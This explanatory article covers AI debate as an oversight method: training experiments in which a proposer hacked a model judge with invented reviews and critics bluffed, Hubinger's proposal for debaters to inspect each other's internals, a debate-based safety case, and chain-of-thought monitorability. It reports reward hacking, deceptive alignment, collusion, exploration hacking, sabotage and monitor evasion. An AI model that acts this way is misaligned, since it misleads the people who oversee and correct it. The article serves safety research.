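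The researchers tested whether the debaters had stopped learning. They matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that proposers improved until about 40% of the way through and critics until about 25%. This suggests that the debaters had stopped improving and weren't just learning slowly. The test also showed no clear sign of the cycles that worried Irving and colleagues, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. But each match paired versions only 5% of training apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

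### How the lone proposer fooled the judge

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

Late in single-player training, the proposer answered 128. Any of the first seven letters could still be on the pile, which gives $2^7=128$ combinations, and the proposer assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first and then the rest. But letter 9 could have been finished before lunch, or it could arrive after some of the others were done. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the right answer is

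$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The proposer followed its calculation with invented reviews in which the critic, Bob, can't find any flaws and the judge calls the logic clean. The real judge then repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

This kind of impersonation appeared about 90% of the time when the proposer was 30% of the way through training, and almost always by the 60% mark. The proposer also used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, even though its weights had not changed.

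In debate, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same hacking behaviour. One likely reason is that an invented review is less useful when a real critic speaks next. Telling the judge to ignore any reviews in the proposer's text might have been a simpler remedy. The judge already had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but none about impersonation.

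Kenton and colleagues tried two other single-player remedies, and both did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the proposer learned to fool it even faster. In the other, the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format interfered with the mathematics.

Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. The gap between training reward and validation reward was much larger for RLVR than for either method that used a judge, and this difference grew when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills apply to fewer problems. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool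 could teach a model to fool it on many others.

### The word limit

Adding a critic did not prevent judge hacking. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, where accuracy collapsed, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text. Other model judges share this bias, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a news report on Google's guidance for businesses that use such judges.

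The critic also has an advantage because it moves after the proposer. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic can read the solution and choose where to attack, while the proposer has to write something that will withstand any attack. They see this partly as a strength of the method, because the proposer can win only with a very convincing solution.

To fix this, they limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and a debater that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to private reasoning or to the proposer's solution. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

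Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Without an answer key, a developer might not notice that a restriction was slightly too loose.

The drawback is that a critic may not be able to explain a subtle mistake clearly in 150 words. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out in 2020 already had around 30 claims each, which would leave about five words per claim.

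### Real gaps, quibbles and bluffs

Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was right. By the end it rarely did, although its usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic behaved the same way under an alternative prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. Under either prompt, it gained reward only when the judge voted against the proposer.

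Many critiques pointed out real gaps. One problem gives two sums that add up to 8 and asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The product gets smaller as the sums move apart. The proposer showed that the first sum can't be less than about 3.62 and assumed that it could equal 3.62, which makes the product about 15.86. In under a hundred words, the critic objected that no positive numbers produce this sum. The judge confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. (The first sum can't in fact go below about 3.81, so the smallest product is about 15.97.)

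Other critiques were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. They occasionally won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

The critic also bluffed. In one debate, the proposer correctly found the two possible values of an unknown and checked a special case separately. The critic claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the solution, but the judge went through the algebra and found no contradiction.

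In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney, who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The trained critic fell short of this ideal. It pointed to specific mistakes, but it also made "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge", using capital letters and insisting that a solution contained an irrefutable flaw.

These critiques provide little support for the hope that competition will bring out deep arguments the judge would never have considered. The useful ones that Kenton and colleagues describe point out a missing or unjustified step, as a teacher marking homework might. This can still improve the reward, because the judge often misses such gaps. But deeper arguments also had little chance to appear in this experiment. The usual prompt was to find a single decisive error, critiques were short, and the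 judge could already solve two thirds of the problems.

It is also unclear how much the critiques' content contributed to the result. The critic may have helped by discouraging the proposer from cheating or prompting the judge to check the solution more carefully. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge's performance stable.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

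To see whether a weaker judge would benefit more from debate, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. These limits made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself.

With this judge, performance was most stable in debates with a rebuttal, less stable in debates without one, and least stable with a lone proposer. Validation accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without one. Rebuttals had no benefit with the standard judge, whose performance was already stable.

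Without a rebuttal, the critic mainly bluffed the weakened judge, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed because it no longer worked through the mathematics in any detail.

A rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to expose such claims. In one example, the critic asked the judge to examine part of the proposer's calculus without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in the proposer's favour. The proposer spoke last here, whereas the critic in the mathematics runs by Wells and colleagues could save its objection for the end.

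The rebuttals also became more aggressive, as the proposer learned to use bold and capital letters and to accuse the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details than it had without a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call this change in the judge's focus a tentative sign that extra turns help, though neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

### Players told to mislead

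In another test, the proposer's prompt told it to solve the problem privately, then hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt but rose to about the same peak, both with and without a critic. By the end, the proposer was solving the problems correctly despite the instruction. The judge again stayed more reliable with debate than with the single-player baseline.

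Early in training, the proposer sometimes revealed its task, for example by writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. On another problem, it had to find the smallest whole number $n$ for which $n$ and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are all different. The correct answer is 4096. The proposer's calculations produced no answer, so it stated 1024 without deriving it. The judge first claimed to recognise 1024 as the known answer, then noticed that its seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2 and rejected it.

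With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. The proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training because the reward rule penalised it for successfully defending a wrong answer but rewarded it for getting a right answer rejected.

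Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change as easily as one that was only following a prompt.

### Fixed critics and draws

Debate with a fixed critic did about as well as the single-player baseline or worse, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train with the proposer.

As a possible explanation, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise in their post that strong training will eventually exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent it is. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together form such a source, so the proposer can gradually learn what gets past both. A critic that keeps learning can respond to the proposer's new tricks. The best-of-n experiment by Gould and colleagues could not have shown this effect.

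However, the evidence that the critic must learn is weak. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the fixed-critic runs and don't name the critics, which they accessed through an API (a software connection to an existing model). These critics may have done badly because they were poor critics rather than because they were fixed. A better test would use a fixed copy of a critic that had already trained with the proposer.

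Allowing draws didn't improve on the baseline either. A draw might have given the critic an alternative to attacking a correct solution, but Kenton and colleagues don't say how they rewarded draws.

### A critic rewarded for the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment. To find out whether it could have learned more, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key on solutions from a fixed proposer. They tried two rewards:

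| The critic earned reward for | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctly classifying the solution as right or wrong | It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems |
| Persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict | It improved, but slowly |

The model could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but had difficulty persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its first opinion, or that its votes varied too much to provide a clear signal. The rewards measure different things, so the gap between the two learning curves doesn't show exactly how much the judge held the critic back.

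The critic's job also differed from that in an ordinary debate, because it had to persuade the judge to accept a solution when the solution was right. The slow progress suggests that making critics more knowledgeable may not help much unless the judge can follow and act on what they say. In a similar result without training, Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only the judges who checked their claims.

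### One domain and related models

These results all come from competition mathematics, where every problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to matter most for tasks without definite answers, such as open-ended research or decisions that depend on people's values. On those tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

Scoring only the final answer also makes the judge's task harder, because a critic may find a real mistake in a solution whose final answer is still right. The judge can't rule against the proposer just because of that mistake and has to work out the answer itself. This removes part of the advantage that the 2018 theory gives a weak judge, which only has to check one disputed step.

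The judge and debaters also belong to the same family of models and have similar designs and training data. People overseeing a far more capable system would not resemble it in these ways, so they might make different mistakes. Lagonsin reports another concern from Google's guidance that model judges may give higher scores to responses from related models. Kenton and colleagues reply that their set-up may still be realistic, because developers may use each generation of models to judge the next.

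Debate also takes more steps than single-player training to reach its peak. Using separate weights to keep the two roles from interfering with each other would double the memory needed.

The method also depends on both debaters trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They assume that training starts with models that don't collude and that the opposing rewards will keep them from learning to.

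The researchers plan to try debate on tasks without an answer key, perhaps using a more powerful model to check the results while smaller models debate and judge. But a proposer could learn tricks that fool both the judge and the stronger model, and then the stronger model's checks would show an improvement that wasn't real.

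## The 2020 proposal to let debaters inspect each other's internals

In the training experiments from 2023 to 2026, critics could attack a finished solution but couldn't see the private reasoning behind it. Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had suggested in 2020 that debaters should be able to look. The ninth of his eleven proposals gives them transparency tools, which turn a model's internal states into something a person or another model can read. It has three parts:

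1. A developer trains two copies of one model, Alice and Bob, to beat each other in debates that a person judges.
2. Each debater can cross-examine copies of the other from earlier in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. Barnes and colleagues developed this technique for their physics debates.
3. Each debater can also use transparency tools on those copies, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous reasoning.

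Each debater can inspect the other. Before her second speech, for example, Alice can examine Bob as he was when he wrote his first speech. That copy of Bob has no information about what Alice will look for, so it can't prepare for the inspection.

Hubinger doesn't say which tools the debaters would use or what form their evidence would take. The proposal also includes no separate reward for a successful inspection, so evidence from a debater's internals affects the reward only if it changes the judge's verdict.

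### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger assesses each proposal partly on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether we would like a model that really did try to maximise the reward. Inner alignment is whether the trained model actually pursues what the reward was meant to encourage.

Debate can fail at either outer or inner alignment. Judge hacking is a failure of outer alignment, because the judge's errors make the reward itself favour wrong answers.

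Inner alignment can fail even with a perfect judge. For example, a model's real aim might be to copy itself onto other companies' computers. During training, it might work out that the developer will change its weights if it gives wrong answers, and so give right ones. It would win the same debates and earn the same rewards as an honest model, and behave differently only when it got a chance to escape. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A judge who reads only the debates can't distinguish the two models, because they write the same things. But their internals may differ, which is why Hubinger adds transparency tools.

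On outer alignment, he argues that the first debater will learn to open with honest and helpful advice if doing so is most likely to win. He leaves open whether it is, though he thinks cross-examination could help.

He sees two difficulties with inner alignment. One is deciding which deception should count against a debater. In his version of the game, Bob has to defend the second most likely answer, so Bob often argues for something he doesn't believe. A tool that detected insincerity would flag Bob in most debates for doing what his role requires. The critics in the mathematics experiments would have the same problem, since they earned reward by attacking correct solutions.

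The developer therefore needs a condition that rules out deceptive alignment but allows Bob to argue his side. Hubinger suggests "per-episode myopia", which means that a model cares only about the result of the current debate. A myopic Bob might bluff to win, but he would have no reason to behave well during training so that he could act differently afterward. Hubinger warns that myopia could be hard to enforce.

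The other difficulty is the training signal. The debaters have to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that inspection can win debates. But they can't practise catching deceptive models unless the developer produces some, which Hubinger calls "the very thing you're trying to avoid doing". A developer could instead give the inspector something to find by prompting a model to mislead, as Kenton and colleagues later did with their proposer. But a model that has been told to deceive may have different internals from one that deceives without being told to.

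### Cost and usefulness

Hubinger also asks whether developers would use each method. He calls a method "training competitive" if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead, and "performance competitive" if the resulting system can do the work people want from advanced AI.

He thinks training through debate is promising because self-play on zero-sum games has worked well for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But a computer can score those games automatically, while his version of debate needs a human judge, which greatly limits the number of debates. Developers could train a model to predict human verdicts, though he expects this to create other problems. Later experiments used model judges, and judge hacking was one of those problems.

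He supports his case for performance with a theorem that, with cross-examination, sufficiently strong debaters can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in NEXP. This class contains PSPACE, as well as problems whose solutions may be too long to write down. The judge can ask separate copies of Alice about small parts of such a solution. No copy has access to the others' questions, so the copies can agree reliably only by describing the same solution. Hubinger compares this with two rival methods that can solve problems in NP, but notes that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical difference may be very small.

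Neither assessment includes the cost of the inspections. Besides paying for the debate itself, the developer would have to store each debater's internals at every turn and pay for the tools to read them.

### An accusation about a payment program

Suppose a company asks whether its new payment program could ever charge a customer twice. The program is too long for the judge to read. Alice says it could not. Bob inspects a copy of Alice from the moment she gave this answer and tells the judge that she knew it was false.

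As evidence, he cites a hypothetical tool that reads a model's activations and reports whether the model treats a given sentence as true. For the sentence "This program can charge a customer twice", the tool's result for Alice is "true". The judge can't get from this result to a verdict without checking several things:

| Bob's claim | What the judge must be able to verify |
|---|---|
| These activations are Alice's | The developer's software recorded them as she gave this answer, and Bob could not alter them |
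| The tool's result was "true" | Running the tool again gives the same result |
| Alice treated the sentence as true | The tool seldom makes this mistake with models like Alice |
| She knew her answer was wrong | She was not just considering the possibility or preparing for Bob's objection |
| Her answer is wrong | What she believed about the program is correct |

Software could do the first two checks, much as it verified quotations in the debates about stories. The 2018 image game also relied on evidence that debaters could not fake. Unlike a pixel's colour, which anyone can see, a list of activations means nothing to the judge without the tool.

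The third check requires the tool's error rates. Suppose Alice believes that one in ten of her answers is wrong. The tool gives a warning for 90% of these answers, and a false alarm for 2% of the answers she believes are right. After a warning, the probability that she believed her answer was wrong is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.02}\approx0.83.$$

This calculation holds only if Bob had to choose the sentence before he saw any results. If he can try 100 sentences and report whichever one produces a warning, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, assuming the errors are independent.

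To get from Alice's belief to her answer, the judge also needs to know how reliable her beliefs are. Suppose her answer is wrong 90% of the time when she believes it is wrong, and 10% of the time when she believes it is right. The table shows how much Bob's evidence should change the judge's mind:

| Probability that | Before the inspection | After a warning for one sentence chosen in advance | After a warning for any of 100 sentences |
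|---|---|---|---|
| Alice believed her answer was wrong | 10% | 83% | 11% |
| Her answer is wrong | 18% | 77% | 19% |

In the last column, Bob has reported a real result from a working tool, yet the judge learns almost nothing from it. The judge therefore needs to know about every reading Bob took. Holland and colleagues describe a related problem in debates with cross-examination, where a debater can slant its reports even if each one is accurate enough to pass. Their partial remedy is to compare reports from several rounds to find a persistent slant, which gives the judge more work. Developers could similarly audit inspectors by comparing their readings from many debates.

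The fourth check is harder because a model may represent a sentence without believing it. Alice might have considered double charging and ruled it out. Bob could cross-examine another copy of her without mentioning his accusation, asking only how the program handles a lost connection. If the copy explained how a customer could pay twice, Alice would find it difficult to claim that she had ruled this out. But a copy determined to deceive could keep giving Alice's original account.

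Bob can avoid most of these problems if the inspection leads him to the fault itself. Suppose the tool also shows which part of the program Alice connected with double charging. Bob looks there and finds that the program resends a payment whenever the bank's confirmation gets lost, without checking whether the first payment went through. The judge can confirm this from a few lines of code or a simple test, without trusting the tool or knowing what Alice believed.

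Inspection could therefore help with some obfuscated arguments. If Alice hid a flaw on purpose, her internals might show where it is. If she followed the recipe that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so Bob can't find it by inspecting her. He might still be able to show that she believed her conclusion was false, which he had no direct way to do in the 2018 game.

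### Judging the answer or the debater

The judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues had instructions to decide solely on whether Alice's original answer was correct. Under that rule, evidence about what she believed is only a clue to the answer. Hubinger's proposal also lets Bob win by exposing deceptive reasoning, but it doesn't say how the judge should weigh deception against a correct answer. The two standards can disagree:

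| Alice's answer | Alice believed it was | Winner if only the answer counts | Winner if only her honesty counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Alice | Alice |
| Right | Wrong | Alice | Bob |
| Wrong | Right | Bob | Alice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Bob | Bob |

In the second row, Alice tried to mislead the judge but gave the right answer by accident. A reward based only on answers would reinforce her attempt to deceive. Inspection could correct the training signal. In the third row, she made an honest mistake. A reward based only on honesty would reinforce that mistake, so training would not make her more accurate.

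If the judge required Alice to be both right and sincere, she would have a reason not to check whether a convenient answer is true, because Bob can't show that she knew something she never worked out. Holding Bob to the same standard would also be unfair, because his role is to attack whatever Alice says.

### Finding evidence and inventing it

The zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to inspect Alice whenever real evidence would win him votes that he couldn't get more easily in another way. Suppose the judge rejects Alice's answer 30% of the time if Bob reports nothing, and 80% of the time if it believes his report of an incriminating reading. If someone exposes the report as false, the rate drops to 10%. When the chance of exposure is $d$, a false report earns Bob an average of

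$$0.8(1-d)+0.1d=0.8-0.7d.$$

| Chance of exposing a false report | Reward for a real reading | Reward for a false report | Reward for reporting nothing | Bob's best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Invent a reading |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Inspect, and invent a reading if there is nothing to find |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.30 | Inspect, and report only real readings |

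If nobody can expose false reports, Bob gets the same reward for an invented reading as for a real one, and inventing one takes less work. Training would then give him no reason to learn to use the tools. False reports stop being worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is above 5/7, or about 71%. The critics in the mathematics experiments already bluffed about solutions that the judge could read in full, so bluffing about activations would probably be more tempting.

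Alice has as much reason to deny a true report as to expose a false one. She can say that she was only considering Bob's likely objection. She can also inspect Bob and tell the judge that he doesn't believe his own accusation, so the judge has to interpret two readings.

A sensible rule would be for the developer's software to take every reading and show the judge all the results. The debaters could choose what to test and argue about what the results mean, but they couldn't invent results or leave any out. The judge would still have to interpret them.

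### Three objections

A judge who can't read activations has to trust someone else's interpretation of them. People trust medical scanners they don't understand after enough testing on known cases, and developers could similarly test interpretability tools on models whose beliefs they know. But a deceptive model may try to fool the tools, which a scanner's subject doesn't usually do. Hubinger thinks it could be very difficult to make tools that withstand such attempts, and error rates from cooperative models wouldn't show how well a tool resists them.

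Training might also teach models to hide whatever the tools inspect. Suppose Alice makes three attempts at a question:

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Deception that the tool detects | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Deception that the tool misses | 0.7 | +0.2 |

The update discourages the deception that the tool detects, but it favours the hidden deception twice as strongly as the honest answer. The problem may be worse when both debaters share weights, because what the model learns as an inspector could also help it avoid detection.

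The main reply is that the inspector keeps learning too. Hubinger also argues that checking for deception during training is probably necessary to prevent it from arising. If a developer checks only at the end, a model that has already become deceptive may be hiding it. On this view, inspection has to start early enough to detect the first clumsy attempts at deception, before the model gets better at it.

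Developers could also keep one tool out of the reward and use it to test the finished model, which would have had no direct training in fooling it. Hubinger cites the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who calls this check a "mulligan", a chance to throw the model away and start again. However, if developers kept retraining until a model passed, they might end up selecting one that the tool couldn't read.

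The third objection is that inspection can expose lies but offers little protection against errors that both debaters share. Alice and Bob are copies of one model, so if she sincerely believes something false, he probably believes it too. Her internals will show no sign of deception, and he will have no reason to look for a mistake.

The copies might also cooperate. *AI safety via debate* relies on opposing rewards to prevent this, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists possible collusion between advanced debaters to deceive the judge as a limitation of simple debate. The copies may have a motive to collude because they share weights. If both have the same hidden goal and Bob exposes it in Alice, the next update may weaken that goal in both. If Bob cared about the goal, he would rather lose the debate than expose her. Per-episode myopia would lead him to expose her, which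 is another reason Hubinger's condition matters.

An advantage of using identical copies is that neither is too weak to inspect the other. A different model might share fewer mistakes with Alice but find her internals harder to interpret. Equal strength doesn't guarantee success, though. Hubinger points out in discussing another proposal that even an overseer stronger than the model could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find.

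### A safety case without mind-reading

UK AISI has taken a different approach to inner alignment. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for a system trained by debate, meaning the reasons and evidence a developer could give for believing that the system is safe where they plan to use it. It is only a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so the judge doesn't have to find out what the system believes.

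The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The setting is one in which so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

In a post about the paper, UK AISI says debate would solve outer alignment under three assumptions about exploration, obfuscated arguments and human input. It says continued training would then solve inner alignment well enough for low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage.

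The sketch describes a system that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers questions from staff but can't run code. Another works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, and does work that would take humans one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

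Debate is still used to assess every answer and action during this work, and the developer regularly updates the system with the same reward as before. If a deceptive system starts to misbehave after deployment, its bad actions should lose reward and become less likely after the next update. The developer doesn't need to detect the deception in advance as long as the system can't do much damage between updates.

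Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in one run, 1% of them are bad on average, and successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions in a run. The system will take 10 bad actions per run on average and, if the errors are independent, will almost never reach 50. But a deceptive system might take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the other four, which also averages 10 per run. The developer therefore needs evidence that errors won't cluster in this way, in addition to the average error rate.

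As an extra check, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates the paper that the system produces several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. A false paper with a 10% chance of passing one debate has a 0.1% chance of passing three independent ones. But the debates may not be independent, since a trick that fools the judge once may well fool the judge again.

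### What the safety case assumes

The exploration assumption is that the debaters haven't avoided strategies that would earn them more reward. Because training reinforces only the arguments that debaters use, a model could protect itself from change by never using certain winning arguments. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and give the example of a debater that withholds good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. They don't know how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice's policy stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would take this as evidence that Alice wasn't exploration hacking.

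In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested debaters that underperform on purpose and reported initial evidence that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in standard reinforcement learning.

UK AISI strongly expects that solving the problem will require new techniques for looking inside models. The safety case therefore still needs transparency tools, but the developer would use them instead of the debaters. The developer would check whether training had worked, so a judge would not have to settle arguments about what an activation means. But a model might still learn to hide from the tools if the developer used their results to train it.

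The second assumption is that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments. For this, Buhl and colleagues rely on prover–estimator debate and its requirement that arguments be stable. They point out that this method, unlike cross-examination, can miss a prover using a word in different senses in different subclaims, because a judge who sees only one subclaim won't notice. The dishonest debater in the physics experiments used "the iceberg" this way. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol can combine prover–estimator debate with cross-examination.

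The third assumption is that the human judgements behind the reward are good enough. Random errors should average out during training, but the debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. In the sketch, a model imitates the human judges, so the developer must also show that this model copies them accurately and doesn't collude with the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

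Readers of UK AISI's post questioned these assumptions. One argued that completely solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment itself, because it would mean getting a model to reveal everything it knows that people can verify. This seems right if the solution must guarantee that the model hides none of that knowledge, but a weaker guarantee might be enough for a system that is only slightly superhuman.

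Another reader doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on explaining difficult truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war" instead. One of the researchers replied that breaking arguments into parts makes manipulation riskier, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency, but was unsure whether this would be enough. The researcher also agreed that the claim about low stakes was the weakest part of the sketch, since a persuasive system might convince staff to relax the restrictions on it.

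Buhl and colleagues say nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis. Even if all three assumptions held, the case would fail in settings where a single action could be disastrous, because the update would come too late. They suggest debating possible actions before the system takes one, which would reduce the number of bad actions but might not eliminate them. Hubinger's inspectors would be most valuable in such settings, because they might find a deceptive plan before the system acts on it.

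## What present tools would let a debater see

No published experiment appears to have measured the effect of giving a debater its opponent's private reasoning or activations. The closest is the debate by Elasky and colleagues, who let everyone read the critic's reasoning but ran no version that kept it private. The inspection that Hubinger proposed in 2020 is therefore untested, although developers could now build a simple version.

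*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper about models that learn goals their developers didn't intend, also links interpretability and debate, discussing both as ways to catch a model that knows its actions are unwanted. It notes that in such proposals the model being evaluated and its evaluator often share weights or activations, and warns that a model may learn to deceive the tools.

### What a critic would gain from a chain of thought

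A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, often trying several approaches and dropping most of them. Much of this is left out of the finished solution. Suppose a proposer's private reasoning includes "This formula fits both samples, so I'll present it as the general result," and the proposer then states the formula confidently in its solution. A critic with access to the reasoning could see that there was no proof and look for a third case where the formula fails.

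OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes that intention down.

A trace (here, the written chain of thought) can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put models under pressure to change their answers. When a model first switched to a wrong answer, a judge model read its reasoning, without the question or the answer key, and named the option the reasoning had settled on.

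On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the model Qwen3-32B gave in 17.5% of the time when it reasoned first and 37.1% of the time when it didn't. In half the cases where it reasoned and still gave in, its reasoning had ended with the right answer (95% confidence interval 35% to 65%).

A critic could use such a trace to show the judge that the proposer had worked out B and then answered D. But these models were giving in to pressure, whereas a proposer that gives a wrong answer in a debate has often made an honest mistake, and its trace will contain the same mistake. The trace might help the critic find the faulty step sooner, but the critic would still have to recognise that the step was wrong.

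In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped, which gives some support for combining trace access with cross-examination.

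### Why written reasoning can mislead

A chain of thought is text the model writes, while the calculations behind each word take place in its activations. A model may settle on an answer first and then write steps that seem to lead to it. In the pressure experiment, when the reasoning concludes B but the model answers D, the written conclusion can't have determined the answer.

A critic also needs to know which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures this by cutting a trace off after a given step and having the model finish it many times. If $Q_k$ is the share of these continuations that reach the original final answer after step $k$, the importance of the step is

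$$A_k=Q_k-Q_{k-1}.$$

Here is an invented example:

| Step in the trace | Continuations that reach the same answer | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 40% | – |
| 1. Restates the problem | 42% | +0.02 |
| 2. "I'm not sure this is allowed, but I'll assume it" | 43% | +0.01 |
| 3. Copies 16 as 61 | 95% | +0.52 |

A critic looking for incriminating language would quote the second step, but the answer depended on the third. The study has model judges estimate these values from the text alone and trains critics to do the same.

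In a debate, software could take the measurement for the judge. Sampling fifty continuations before a disputed step and fifty after it would take a manageable amount of compute, but measuring every step of a long trace would take a lot. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a step can score near zero if the model would have reached the same idea later without it, and a step that scores high influenced the answer but may still be correct.

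### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Traces may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Control here means a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on purpose. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had presented the lack of this ability as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. According to Forkast (2026), a news site, the control score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

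The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability for most output lengths, so the decline can't be due only to Astra writing less.

OpenAI also pushed Astra to evade its monitors in adversarial tests. The model could deliberately underperform without detection, and sometimes escaped notice when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Its alignment tests also suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

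The adversarial tests show what Astra can hide when asked to. They are more relevant to debate than to ordinary use, because a proposer whose critic can read its reasoning always has an incentive to keep damaging material out of that reasoning, even if nobody tells it to.

Another concern is reasoning that models never write down. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes the next word. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead efforts towards an industry standard.

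*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) measures how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control one when they have it. Models reasoned better without one if they had been better at predicting text before further training, or if their architecture had been changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

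OpenAI's earlier study found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. The two findings are compatible, because a model can gain the ability to control its reasoning without using it. But debate training is a form of reinforcement learning, and giving the critic access to the reasoning trace would reward the proposer for using that ability.

### What happens when the critic attacks the trace

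OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026), one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read that reasoning.

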